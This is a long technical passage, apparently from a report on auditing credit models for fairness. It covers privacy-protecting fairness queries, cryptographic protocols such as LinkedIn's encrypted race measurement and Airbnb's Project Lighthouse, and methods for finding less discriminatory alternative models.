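With ε = 10, smooth sensitivity kept the average error to 1.2 points in the smaller set, while leakage stayed at the level of guessing. Very small groups were harder to protect. In artificial data on 1,000 people with ε = 50, the average error was 14.9 points when the smaller group had 10 members and 4.5 points when it had 100. Leakage was also higher for the group of 10, at 65 per cent compared with 55 per cent for the group of 100.

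These errors are much smaller than the method's formula implies. For 40 queries on 100 people with ε = 5, the formula gives typical noise of about 2,000 points, yet the reported average error is 7.8. Either the experiments added less noise than the theorem requires, or they measured error in a way that hides most of it. The results are good evidence that modest noise prevents this way of recovering groups, but a lender should not expect the same accuracy with the full guarantee.

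The values of ε are also high. If the compliance team gave developers the complete list of applicants' groups after swapping each label with a probability of 0.7 per cent, the list would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 5, although more than 99 per cent of the labels would be right. With ε = 10, the team would need to swap only about one label in 22,000. The low leakage at these settings therefore depends on what the developers tried, and a cleverer attempt might reveal more.

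### How the losses add up

Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. If the team answers ten queries with ε = 1 each, the combined guarantee is ε = 10, and the limit on the change in odds rises from 2.7-fold to about 22,000-fold. If the team accepts a small δ, the total ε can grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

The team can instead set a total ε for all queries and add more noise to each answer. The table shows the median error, in percentage points, for the invented lender with a total ε of 1.

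| Queries | Noise fitted to the data | Noise fitted to the worst case | One noisy copy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 35 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 69 | 6 |
| 5 | 19 | 174 | 6 |
| 10 | 111 | 347 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,155 | 695 | 6 |

Fitted noise is much better for the first few queries. It then gets worse quickly, because a larger m brings the discount closer to 1 and the worst case starts to count again. By 20 queries it is worse than the simpler method, and the noise from both is far outside the range of possible gaps.

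The last column shows a different design, in which the team swaps each applicant's label once, with a probability of 27 per cent, and keeps the altered list. It answers every query from that list and corrects the result for the known rate of swapping. Developers could at most reconstruct the altered labels, so further queries cause no additional loss of privacy. This design is less accurate than fitted noise for a single query, but more accurate for two or more. It also suits comparisons between similar models, because much of the error is the same for both and cancels out.

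*P2NIA* (2025) applies the same principle to outside audits. The audited company releases one differentially private dataset, which may be synthetic, and the auditor can calculate any number of fairness measures on it without further loss of privacy.

LinkedIn also alters labels before using them. It randomly changes 5.26 per cent of members' self-reported races, which corresponds to ε = 4.5, according to Osoba and colleagues. They acknowledge that this alone is weak protection and rely on other safeguards as well. Because LinkedIn keeps no labels between tests, it presumably makes new random changes each time, which would weaken the formal guarantee with every test. Keeping one altered list would avoid this, but LinkedIn decided against permanently storing false information about members' race.

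Osoba and colleagues contrast this with two other companies. Meta adds noise to the totals instead of the individual labels. Airbnb uses k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. That prevents someone from picking out a single record in a released table, but it doesn't limit what they can learn by combining many results.

### Rounding, pass or fail, and other limits

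Many compliance teams will prefer a rule they can explain in a sentence, and the easiest is to round scores to whole percentage points. In the two-model example, the gap falls by 0.5 points if the applicant is in group B and rises by 0.125 points if the applicant is in group A. If the decimals of the true gap are equally likely to take any value, the fall changes the rounded score half the time and the rise changes it one time in eight. Rounding therefore hides many individuals' group membership, but it doesn't guarantee that protection to anyone.

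A pass or fail result reveals less than the score itself. Suppose the lender passes models with a gap of at most 5 points. There are about 2^717 ways to choose the 200 members of group B from 1,000 people, so developers need at least about 717 answers to reliably identify everyone's group. But a single answer can expose one person. If a model only just passes, and it fails after one applicant's decision is changed, the developers learn that applicant's group. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows formally that keeping answers short does not make them differentially private.

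Another common rule is to report nothing about groups below a minimum size. This protects very small groups, but it would not have stopped the leak in the two-model example, because both scores cover all 200 members of group B and only the difference between them exposes the applicant. LinkedIn combines minimum population sizes with legal approval and bans on certain measurements, partly to prevent such comparisons.

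A better rule would be to refuse a query if the new model's decisions differ from an earlier model's for only a few people. The refusal would reveal nothing about groups, because it depends only on decisions the developers already know. But developers could learn something about who belongs to which group by combining three or more scores, so this rule also needs a limit on the number of queries.

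One lender in the study by Black and colleagues caps how many times its developers can run an "automatic bias estimator", which lets them check models for disparate impact while building them, without seeing anyone's race. A lawyer there explained that someone could otherwise, in theory, run 150 versions of a model through it, which would be "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

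The cap makes it much harder to recover everyone's group, but two exact scores can still reveal one person's group. Developers who share an audit set also have to share one cap, because they could pool their scores. A cap works best when combined with noise or coarse answers.

The compliance team can also test models on people the developers don't know about. Hamman and colleagues assume that both teams have the same test records apart from the protected attributes, so developers can tell whose decision changed. If the compliance team runs each model itself on a separate audit set, developers cannot easily connect a change in the fairness score with a person, unless they know or can guess who is in the set. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from adding noise, but the audit set may not represent the applicants the developers built the model for. Using a separate audit set is probably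 the best first step for a lender with plenty of applicants.

### Models fitted to the audit set

Repeated queries can do harm even if they don't reveal anyone's group. Developers who keep adjusting a model until its score improves may end up with one that looks fair only on the audit set.

The lender's gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 3.9 points, which is roughly how much the result would typically vary between samples of 1,000 applicants. If the developers submitted 20 models that all had a true gap of 15 points, and the chance errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 measured gaps would be about 7.7 points on average. The lender would appear to have nearly halved the gap, but future applicants would still face a gap of 15 points. Real models resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and the apparent improvement would be smaller.

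An experiment on accuracy by Dwork and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. They created 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 inputs of pure noise, so no model could predict better than a coin toss. They then used both sets to choose 500 inputs for a model, which scored over 63 per cent on the test set although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

The same problem affects the search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap on another. Such a rule can memorise the people in both datasets, so it may be useless for new applicants. Other researchers call doing this deliberately "D-hacking".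 But when Laufer and colleagues generated many alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data too, sometimes with no loss of performance.

### Reusing an audit set safely

Differential privacy can also limit this second harm. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that if answers depend very little on any one record, an analyst cannot use them to fit a model closely to the particular people in the data. The noise that Hamman and colleagues propose does not automatically give the same guarantee, because it protects only a person's group, while the 2014 theorem requires protection of the whole record.

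Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a reusable holdout, a test set that an analyst can consult many times. For each query, their algorithm compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the difference is within a threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the test result with added noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. The number of queries can be very large as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-toss experiment, the algorithm prevented the false 63 per cent result, and in a second experiment with 20 useful inputs, the analyst could still find a good model.

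A lender with two teams cannot copy this design directly, because it relies on an analyst who can see group labels in the training data, and the lender's developers cannot. If the compliance team calculated the gap on the training data and returned it exactly, the answers would expose the groups of the people in that data, even though the audit set would stay protected. The team would have to add noise to those answers as well.

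Yes-or-no answers are easier to adapt. Dwork and colleagues describe a version that limits both the total number of queries and the number of "yes" answers. If developers may submit up to 100 models but must stop after three passes, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers instead of 2^100, so the developers can learn far less about the audit set. This works best when passes are rare. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also uses only yes-or-no answers, to check hypotheses before publication. Such limits control overfitting but don't guarantee privacy, since one pass or fail can still expose a person's group.

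The older remedy is to test the final model on a fresh audit set. The compliance team could let developers query half of its records and use the other half only once, for that test. At the invented lender, each half would have 100 members of group B, and the standard error of the gap would rise from 3.9 to 5.5 points. The increase would be larger if group B were smaller.

New applicants supply more data over time. The team can calculate the statistical parity gap for them as soon as it has their groups and a model's decisions. The equal opportunity gap takes longer to check, because the lender may wait years to find out who repays.

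## Can both teams compute a fairness score without showing each other their data?

To answer a fairness query, the compliance team usually needs each applicant's group and the model's decision on that applicant. Secure two-party computation, a branch of cryptography, lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without either seeing the other's. The compliance team keeps the group data private, the development team does the same with the decisions, and they reveal only the score.

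Many lenders don't need encrypted computation, because their compliance teams are allowed to see both teams' data. It is more useful where nobody should hold a complete table of names, races and outcomes, or where a software company supplies the model and wants to keep it secret. The fairness score can still reveal group membership even when the data is encrypted, so limits on queries still matter.

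### How LinkedIn's protocol works

LinkedIn uses a system of this kind to check its ranking algorithms for racial bias, and Osoba and colleagues published the details in June 2026. The company's responsible AI team acts as the compliance team and holds each member's probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups, mostly from BISG. A product team acts as the development team and holds its model's scores and the outcomes.

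The teams first have to match their records without showing each other their lists of members. Each team turns a member's ID into a number, h, using the same public formula, and raises it to a secret power. The order of the two secret powers makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

For example, if h = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, and we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, raising 5 to the power 3 gives 10, and raising 10 to the power 7 gives 14. In the opposite order, the results are 17 and then 14 again. With very large numbers, nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the ID. LinkedIn applies the same principle with an elliptic curve instead of remainders.

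The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The responsible AI team encrypts the IDs with its secret power and the race probabilities with a separate key. It sends both to the product team and deletes its readable table.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own secret power, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own list of IDs, along with a test value for each member, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. It sends these too.
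4. The responsible AI team encrypts the product team's IDs a second time. A member who is in both tables now has the same doubly encrypted ID in each, so the team can match the rows. It then deletes the IDs.
5. The responsible AI team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the encrypted test values.
6. It disguises the encrypted sums and sends them to the product team, which decrypts them and works out each group's average.

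Step 5 requires a form of encryption that allows addition. LinkedIn uses the Paillier system, in which n is the product of two secret prime numbers. To encrypt a value m, the product team picks a random number r and calculates:

E(m) = (1 + n)ᵐ × rⁿ, keeping the remainder after dividing by n².

Multiplying two encrypted values adds the exponents of (1 + n), so the product encrypts the sum of the original values. Raising an encryption of m to the power w gives an encryption of w × m. The responsible AI team can therefore weight and add values that it cannot read. The method cannot compare or sort encrypted values, so the product team does any comparison before encrypting.

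### A sum for three applicants

Suppose the invented lender used this protocol to compare approval rates for three applicants. The compliance team has the probabilities and the development team has the decisions.

| Applicant | Probability of group A | Probability of group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 (approved) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 (refused) |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 (approved) |

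Paillier encryption works on whole numbers, so the compliance team multiplies the probabilities by 10. For group B, it raises the three encrypted decisions to the powers 9, 6 and 2 and multiplies the results. This gives an encryption of:

9 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 11.

The developers also send an encrypted 1 for each applicant. The compliance team applies the same weights to these and gets an encryption of 9 + 6 + 2 = 17. The approval rate for group B is 11/17, but the compliance team cannot divide encrypted numbers. It multiplies both encrypted sums by a random number, say 23, and sends the results to the developers, who decrypt them to get 253 and 391. Dividing the first by the second gives 64.7 per cent. For group A, the sums are 9 and 13. The compliance team multiplies them by a different random number, 31, so the developers see 279 and 403 and get a rate of 69.2 per cent. The gap is 4.5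 percentage points.

This mask often fails to hide the two original sums, although Osoba and colleagues state that it does. The developers can reduce 253/391 to its lowest terms, 11/17, which are the original sums if those sums have no common factor. Two large random whole numbers have no common factor about 61 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the developers recover the sums only up to their common factor. The loss of privacy is small when each sum covers thousands of people, but it matters more if the developers can compare two tests that differ by only one person.

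The protocol can also give the result to the compliance team alone, which suits lenders that don't show developers the gap. The compliance team could add a random number to each encrypted sum, have the developers decrypt and return the disguised sums, and then subtract the random numbers.

Both versions depend on the teams following the rules. If the responsible AI team secretly kept its original table, it could use the probabilities to recognise many of the matched rows, because few members share both a surname and a postcode. It would learn who was in the test but not their test values, which only the product team can decrypt. To reduce such risks, LinkedIn keeps the keys only in working memory and destroys them after each session. The two teams' programs run on the same computing cluster, so LinkedIn also has to control who can access each program's files.

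### LinkedIn's settings and results

The responsible AI team adds its random changes to members' self-reported races before combining the reports with the BISG estimates. A self-report would still stand out because it gives one group a probability of 1. The team therefore lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount and divides the difference among the other groups. About 90 per cent of the highest BISG probabilities are below that threshold, so this clipping leaves most estimates unchanged.

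To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the responsible AI team draws 1,000 random samples with replacement from the matched table and repeats the encrypted sums for each. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each group. LinkedIn counts a gap as evidence of bias only if the intervals of different groups do not overlap.

This is a strict standard. If the invented lender used it on its 1,000 applicants, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 3.4 points on either side of group A's approval rate and 6.9 points on either side of group B's. The intervals would separate only if the gap was more than 10.3 points, whereas an ordinary test of the difference would detect a gap of 7.7. With six groups there are 15 pairs to compare, so the strictness prevents some false alarms. But it also makes overlapping intervals weak evidence of equal treatment, especially as the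 intervals don't account for errors in the race estimates.

Osoba and colleagues report two measurements of working systems, the first of an algorithm that ranks LinkedIn members. The test compares people in neighbouring ranks to check whether the lower-ranked person later proved more relevant. If that happens regularly when the lower-ranked person belongs to a particular group, the algorithm is ranking that group too low. To have enough pairs, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. It found no significant sign of bias in the top six ranks.

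The second measurement tested whether an algorithm that recommends items to members served all six groups equally well. It used a standard score for how well a list puts the most relevant items first. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped at the 96 per cent level, so LinkedIn rated the bias as low. But every group's average score was below 80 per cent of the average for the algorithm's full test data. This could not happen if both sets of people were the same, because the overall average would then be a weighted average of the groups' averages. Osoba and colleagues say the most likely reason is that LinkedIn had to leave out members outside the United States and residents of some American states with their own privacy laws. The result may therefore not apply to those people.

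The encrypted arithmetic seems reliable. In a test on 40,000 artificial ranked lists with known gaps, the system's answers were within 0.0003 of the true values. The race estimates are a bigger source of error. LinkedIn has not adjusted BISG for its own members. Also, someone whose name and address fit several groups counts almost equally in each, which pulls measured gaps towards zero.

Relying only on self-reports would cause a different problem. LinkedIn's system estimated that 23.3 per cent of white members and 21.9 per cent of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier analysis of members who had reported their race gave 34.6 and 33.4 per cent. The gap between the two groups was similar, but the members who reported their race were far more likely to hold senior jobs than members in general.

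The system was also expensive to build. Osoba and colleagues found that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable program run by one team, because many faults appeared only when the two sides exchanged data.

### Airbnb and Meta

Two other American companies built systems for measuring racial gaps without keeping a readable record of each user's race. They divided the data differently:

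| | LinkedIn | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Meta's Variance Reduction System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of race data | BISG and some self-reports | People judging names and photos | BISG |
| Who handles race data | Responsible AI team | Outside partner, then Airbnb's anti-discrimination team | Meta, with outside help |
| Main protection | Encrypted calculation and noise on self-reports | Grouping similar records and destroying links to accounts | Noise on totals |
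| Finding | No significant gaps in two tests | Booking gap of 2.7 points in 2021 and 1.4 in 2023 | More even ad delivery at a higher cost |
| Status | In use in 2026 | In use in December 2024 | Unclear |

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, after Black travellers reported that hosts were turning them away. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests, then adjusts the counts so that at least k guests share each combination of the two. It gives each guest a random number and sends the number, first name and photo to an outside research partner. The partner's staff record the race they perceive and return it with the random number.

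Airbnb encrypts the file of names and photos so that only the partner can open it, and destroys the link between random numbers and accounts. Otherwise its own staff could trace a random number to a photo, and the photo to an account.

Blurring the counts isn't enough. If five guests have the same counts and all appear white, anyone who knows a guest is among them learns that guest's perceived race. Airbnb therefore changes one of the five labels at random. An attacker who guessed "white" would still be right most of the time. Basu and colleagues accept this because they aim to prevent certainty about large numbers of people, and someone who wanted to target a few guests could look at their photos.

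Airbnb rejected BISG as too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely. Perceived race also fits Airbnb's question better, because hosts react to a guest's name and face regardless of how the guest identifies. A lender that never meets its applicants has less reason to use this approach.

The protection makes small changes harder to detect. In simulations with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, a k of 5 or 10 raised the smallest reliably detectable change in the gap by up to 0.25 percentage points, and a k of 100 raised it by 0.25 to 0.5 points. Airbnb can offset this with larger samples.

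The first results used a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, according to Fortune (2022). Guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4 per cent of the time, and guests perceived as white 94.1 per cent. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports rates of 94.8 and 96.2 per cent for 2023, so the gap had nearly halved. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Guests perceived as Black were 46 per cent more likely than guests perceived as white to fail in 2021, and 37 per cent more likely in 2023.

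Airbnb partly credits its own changes, such as letting more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require a host's approval. That is plausible, but comparing two years cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effects of everything else that happened. Wider use of Instant Book can also narrow the gap without making any host less biased.

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) goes beyond measurement by changing which housing advertisements people see. Meta built it under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination in advertising. "Variance" is the difference between the mix of people an advertisement could reach and the mix who see it.

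*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested VRS with real advertisements. VRS reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The paper's alternative method reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS, which suggests the extra expense was avoidable.

They also criticise the terms of the settlement. Meta counts views instead of people, so ten views by one Black user count the same as one view each by ten Black users. It may also close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group, and it may apply VRS only to small advertisers. Better encryption would not fix these problems, because they come from what the parties agreed to measure.

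### Training a model on encrypted data

LinkedIn's system tests finished models. Training a model to have a smaller gap is harder because the algorithm needs group information while it adjusts the weights. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón et al., 2018) showed that a model builder and a regulator can train such a model together without either learning anyone's group.

Each applicant splits their group label into two random-looking numbers. Suppose the label is 1, and the calculation keeps only remainders after dividing by 100. The applicant picks 37 at random for the regulator and gives the model builder 1 − 37, which is 64 in this arithmetic. Neither party can learn the label from its own number, but the two numbers add up to 101, which leaves the label, 1. The regulator and the model builder then train the model together using these shares, without ever reconstructing a label.

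The training minimises prediction error subject to a limit, c:

|(1/n) × sum of (zᵢ − z̄) × sᵢ| ≤ c.

Here zᵢ is 1 if applicant i is in group B and 0 otherwise, z̄ is group B's share of the n applicants, and sᵢ is the applicant's score, a weighted sum of the permitted inputs. The expression inside the bars is the covariance between group and score, which again equals the two groups' shares multiplied together and then by the difference between their average scores. At the invented lender, the product of the shares is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so limiting the difference in average scores to 0.05 would require c = 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008.

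During training, the model builder sees the ordinary inputs and the finished model, and the regulator sees neither. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a way to certify an existing model. During certification, the regulator sees the ordinary inputs but not the model, and both parties learn whether the model passed.

The finished model can still reveal some information. If the limit affected the training, the covariance will be very close to c, so a developer who knows c and every applicant's score can learn roughly as much as they would from the answer to a fairness query. Kilbertus and colleagues' method can prevent this by also hiding the ordinary inputs from the model builder, which doubles the computation required. But developers who cannot look at their data may miss errors in it.

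On a laptop, ten passes through the training data took one minute for 512 records, 43 minutes for 16,384 and 111 minutes for 65,536. Certification took less than a second. Accuracy stayed within 4 per cent of an unencrypted method. Results were weakest on data with seven protected attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training set. On that data, the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction as the limit tightened.

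The privacy guarantee holds only if the two parties follow the protocol and don't combine their shares. That is a reasonable assumption about a company and an independent regulator, but a weaker one about two teams at one lender, because a senior manager could order both to hand over their shares.

de Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou (2020), in *CryptoCredit*, designed a system for banks with separate compliance and development teams. They work at MIT and JPMorgan. The compliance team encrypts the entire dataset with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data, not only sums. The developers train on the encrypted data and return an encrypted model, which only the compliance team can read. They learn the names of the columns and which ones are protected, but they see none of the values.

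The teams look for proxy variables by comparing each input's weight with and without the protected attribute, as in the earlier linear example. The developers train both versions of the model, and the compliance team calculates for each input:

W = (difference between the weights)² / (sum of their squared standard errors).

If W is above about 3.9, the compliance team treats the input as a proxy variable and removes it. The teams repeat the process until no input fails.

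De Castro and colleagues tried the test on the Adult income data, with age as the protected attribute. Two of the 87 inputs failed in a linear model. Adding age to the model changed the weight for people who had never married from −0.078 to −0.006 and the weight for widowed people from 0.090 to 0.009. After the researchers replaced the seven marital categories with "married" and "unmarried", no input failed, and accuracy remained at 83 per cent.

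They concluded that the new model was independent of age, but the test cannot show that. It relies on the usual significance formula, which missed every proxy effect in Huang and Hooker's study of insurance prices. The test also found no proxies in a logistic model of the same data, and that result is open to the same doubt.

Training one encrypted logistic model took about 45 minutes on an eight-core server. Only three of those minutes went to the training itself, and the rest went to refreshing the encrypted values, which otherwise become unreadable after many calculations. The compliance team could refresh them much faster because it has the key. Each round requires one model without protected attributes and another for each attribute under test, so testing race, sex and age would take about three hours if the compliance team didn't do the refreshing.

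Since then, LinkedIn has begun using encrypted measurement regularly and at large scale, but its system does not train models. Both training methods also cover only simple models, in which each input has a single weight. Lenders that use large collections of decision trees would need a different method.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A lender could pass a test with one model and use another for real applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing any weight almost certainly changes the code, but nobody can work out the weights from it. When a model passes, the regulator keeps the model's code. An applicant who doubts a decision can ask the regulator to check it. The lender supplies a model under encryption, the protocol confirms that the model's code matches the one the regulator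 kept, and the applicant learns whether that model gives the same decision.

This catches a lender only if an affected applicant asks for a check. Suppose the invented lender passes the test with its 5-point-gap model, which approves 106 people in group B, but uses the 15-point-gap model, which approves 90. At least 16 people in group B lose loans that the tested model would have given them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of asking for a check, there is a 44 per cent chance that nobody does.

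*Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) describes a system that lets anyone check a published fairness score. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each record has one of eight combinations of group, true outcome and predicted outcome. Each combination has a code number, chosen so that the sum of all the records' codes shows how many records have each combination. With three records, the codes are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, so a sum of 129 can only come from two records with the code 64 and one with the code 1. With more records, the codes are further apart.

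The company hides each code, pᵢ, by publishing:

Cᵢ = g^(xᵢyᵢ) × g^(pᵢ),

where g is a public number, xᵢ is a secret random number and yᵢ is the sum of the x values before record i minus the sum of those after it. For three records:

x₁(−x₂ − x₃) + x₂(x₁ − x₃) + x₃(x₁ + x₂) = 0.

Multiplying all the published values therefore cancels the random parts and leaves g raised to the sum of the codes. The company states how many records have each combination, and anyone can check that the counts give the same result. A zero-knowledge proof for each record shows that the record contains one of the eight valid codes.

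These counts are enough to calculate both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The paper's formulas mistakenly divide by the total number of records instead of the size of each group. For the invented lender, this would turn an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 into 0.19. Anyone can correct the error using the published counts.

The process took about 15 hours on a laptop for 3,166 records. The company can do nearly 13 hours of this work before it has a model, but checking the proofs takes another two and a half hours.

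The proofs show that the counts match the hidden records, but not that the predictions came from the model a lender uses on real people. To show that, the lender would have to publish a hash of its model and prove that each decision follows from a model with that hash. This proof takes more computation for larger models because it has to cover every step of the model's calculation. No proof of this kind helps if the audited party supplies false or unrepresentative records.

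Secure hardware offers another way to check the model. Toreini and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Park and colleagues that runs the fairness audit in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it ran. If the lender used the same kind of hardware for real applications, an auditor could compare the signed statements from the audit and the live system to confirm that the same model was used in both. This is usually much faster than calculating on encrypted data, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the lender has to run its live model on suitable machines.

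## How can the compliance team help correct the model?

The compliance team at the invented lender can see a 15-point gap that only the developers can close, and any help it gives may reveal to them something about who is in group B. The team can name an input for the developers to drop, which takes little work and reveals little. At the other extreme, it can train the model itself or change the model's decisions. The table lists the main options.

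| What the compliance team does | What the developers receive | Does each decision need the applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests inputs to drop | Names of inputs | No |
| Chooses among candidate models | The number of the winner | No |
| Steers the training | Weights, verdicts or altered labels | No |
| Trains the model itself | A finished model | No |
| Corrects the scores of a finished model | A formula in permitted inputs | No |
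| Sets a separate cut-off for each group | Cut-offs, and decisions that depend on them | Yes |

### Dropping inputs

Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute to a gap between groups and changed or removed them, as Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) explain in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Developers who receive a message such as "drop the district" learn that the district is related to a protected attribute, but almost nothing about any one applicant.

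This remedy often fails. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested tools from seven financial technology companies on credit models and asked the companies how to make the models fairer. Two responses were to drop the inputs most closely related to the gap, which did not significantly narrow it and made the predictions considerably worse. As in the district example, the remaining inputs can act as proxies in place of a dropped one.

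Automated searches for alternative models did better in the same study, and they still worked on data with a different mix of applicants. One of these searches fits the two-team arrangement well because it used no group data. It varied the inputs and training settings to produce many models, which a separate compliance team could then evaluate.

### Choosing among candidates

Models can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently, because training usually involves random choices, such as which records to train on. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained common types of model thousands of times on public datasets. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five points.

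To use this variation, the developers train several candidate models, and the compliance team tests them all and chooses one. Suppose the invented lender has four candidates that each approve 570 people. A "good loan" goes to someone who would repay, and accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that are right. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that group B does better.

| Candidate | Approved, A | Approved, B | Good loans | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
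|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current model | 480 | 90 | 498 | 74.6% | 15 | 10 |
| 2. District dropped | 472 | 98 | 484 | 71.8% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3. Retrained | 464 | 106 | 498 | 74.6% | 5 | −0.1 |
| 4. Retrained again | 456 | 114 | 490 | 73.0% | 0 | −5.6 |

If the lender will accept losing up to 1 point of accuracy, candidate 3 is the best choice. If it will accept losing 2 points, candidate 4 has the smallest statistical parity gap, although people in group A who would repay now do worse than their counterparts in group B. According to Black and colleagues, some lenders build thousands of candidates and pick the fairest of those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance.

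A slightly less accurate model can cost a lender a lot of money. Gillis and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to cover one default. By that rule, candidates 1 and 3 each earn 498 − 3 × 72 = 282 units of profit, and candidate 4 earns 490 − 3 × 80 = 250, or 11 per cent less. American regulators have not settled how much an alternative may cost. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that guidance on credit has called for both "approximately equally effective" and "equally effective" alternatives.

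The lender Upstart and its independent monitor reached an impasse over this question. In September 2022 the monitor, led by the law firm Relman Colfax, described a model that would probably have been a viable less discriminatory alternative, but Upstart had already updated its own model. They then disagreed about how to judge whether an alternative performs comparably. Relman Colfax wanted to allow for uncertainty in estimates of a model's performance. Upstart objected that the monitor's alternative would sacrifice too much accuracy and proposed a different one, but the monitor did not validate its benefits, according to Upstart's investor website.

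The monitor's concern about uncertainty was reasonable. If candidates 1 and 4 disagree about 100 applicants, the 1.6-point difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so it could easily be chance. But a lender that reasons this way every year could keep adopting slightly worse models without ever seeing a clear loss.

Telling developers only which model won reveals little about applicants' groups. A choice among four candidate models gives them at most as much information as two yes-or-no answers, and a choice among 10,000 gives about as much as 13. They would need about 717 such answers to identify everyone's group. A full ranking would reveal far more than the winner alone. The compliance team should still discard near-duplicate models first, because a choice between them can reveal a single applicant's group, as exact fairness scores can.

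### What a search can find

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search that uses group data only to choose among trained models. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew 100 at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and tested it on another. On the Adult income data, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The chosen random forests were also slightly better at telling high earners from others, while the chosen logistic models were slightly worse. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 records and an already small gap, the search made no reliable difference.

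The winner was often not the best of the 100 on new data. It was the best 73 per cent of the time for decision trees on the Adult data, but 30 to 37 per cent of the time for random forests, and less than 2 per cent of the time for any type of model on the German data. An honest search can therefore miss a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap.

Laufer and colleagues also asked when a better model must exist. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the approval rate among people who would repay minus λ times the rate among those who would not, where λ is the relative cost of a bad loan. If group A has the higher repayment rate, an equally useful rule with no statistical parity gap exists whenever U is no higher than:

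U* = 1 − min(N_A/n₊, λN_B/n₋) × (difference in repayment rates).

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers who would and would not repay. For the invented lender with λ = 1:

U* = 1 − min(800/680, 200/320) × 0.10 = 0.9375.

A perfect model would approve exactly those who would repay, which leaves a 10-point gap. Approving 20 more people in group B would close the gap and lower U by 20/320 = 0.0625, from 1 to 0.9375. The lender's actual model has U = 498/680 − 72/320 = 0.51, far below that limit, so its managers cannot argue that a gap is mathematically unavoidable at their level of accuracy. But the alternative rule in the proof can use perfect knowledge of who will repay, so the proof doesn't show that the lender could build an equally accurate model without a gap from the inputs it has.

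Finding the best alternative is also hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But a firm with full information about the population can get as close to the best as it likes in reasonable time.

Gillis and colleagues search exhaustively, but only among linear models. An alternative qualifies if, compared with the current model, it refuses no larger a share of people who would repay and approves no larger a share of people who would default. Their program searches for the qualifying model with the smallest gap and calculates a lower limit on the gap any qualifying model could have. If the model's gap equals that limit, no qualifying linear model has a smaller gap on those data. The search needs group labels, so the compliance team has to run it, but the resulting model doesn't use them.

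In 18 audits on three public datasets, the program found a model with a smaller gap every time, and in 14 it proved that the model was the best possible. For some audits, the researchers allowed error rates up to half a point higher. In one audit of FICO credit data, which compared people with thin and full credit files rather than races or sexes, the difference in wrongful refusals fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

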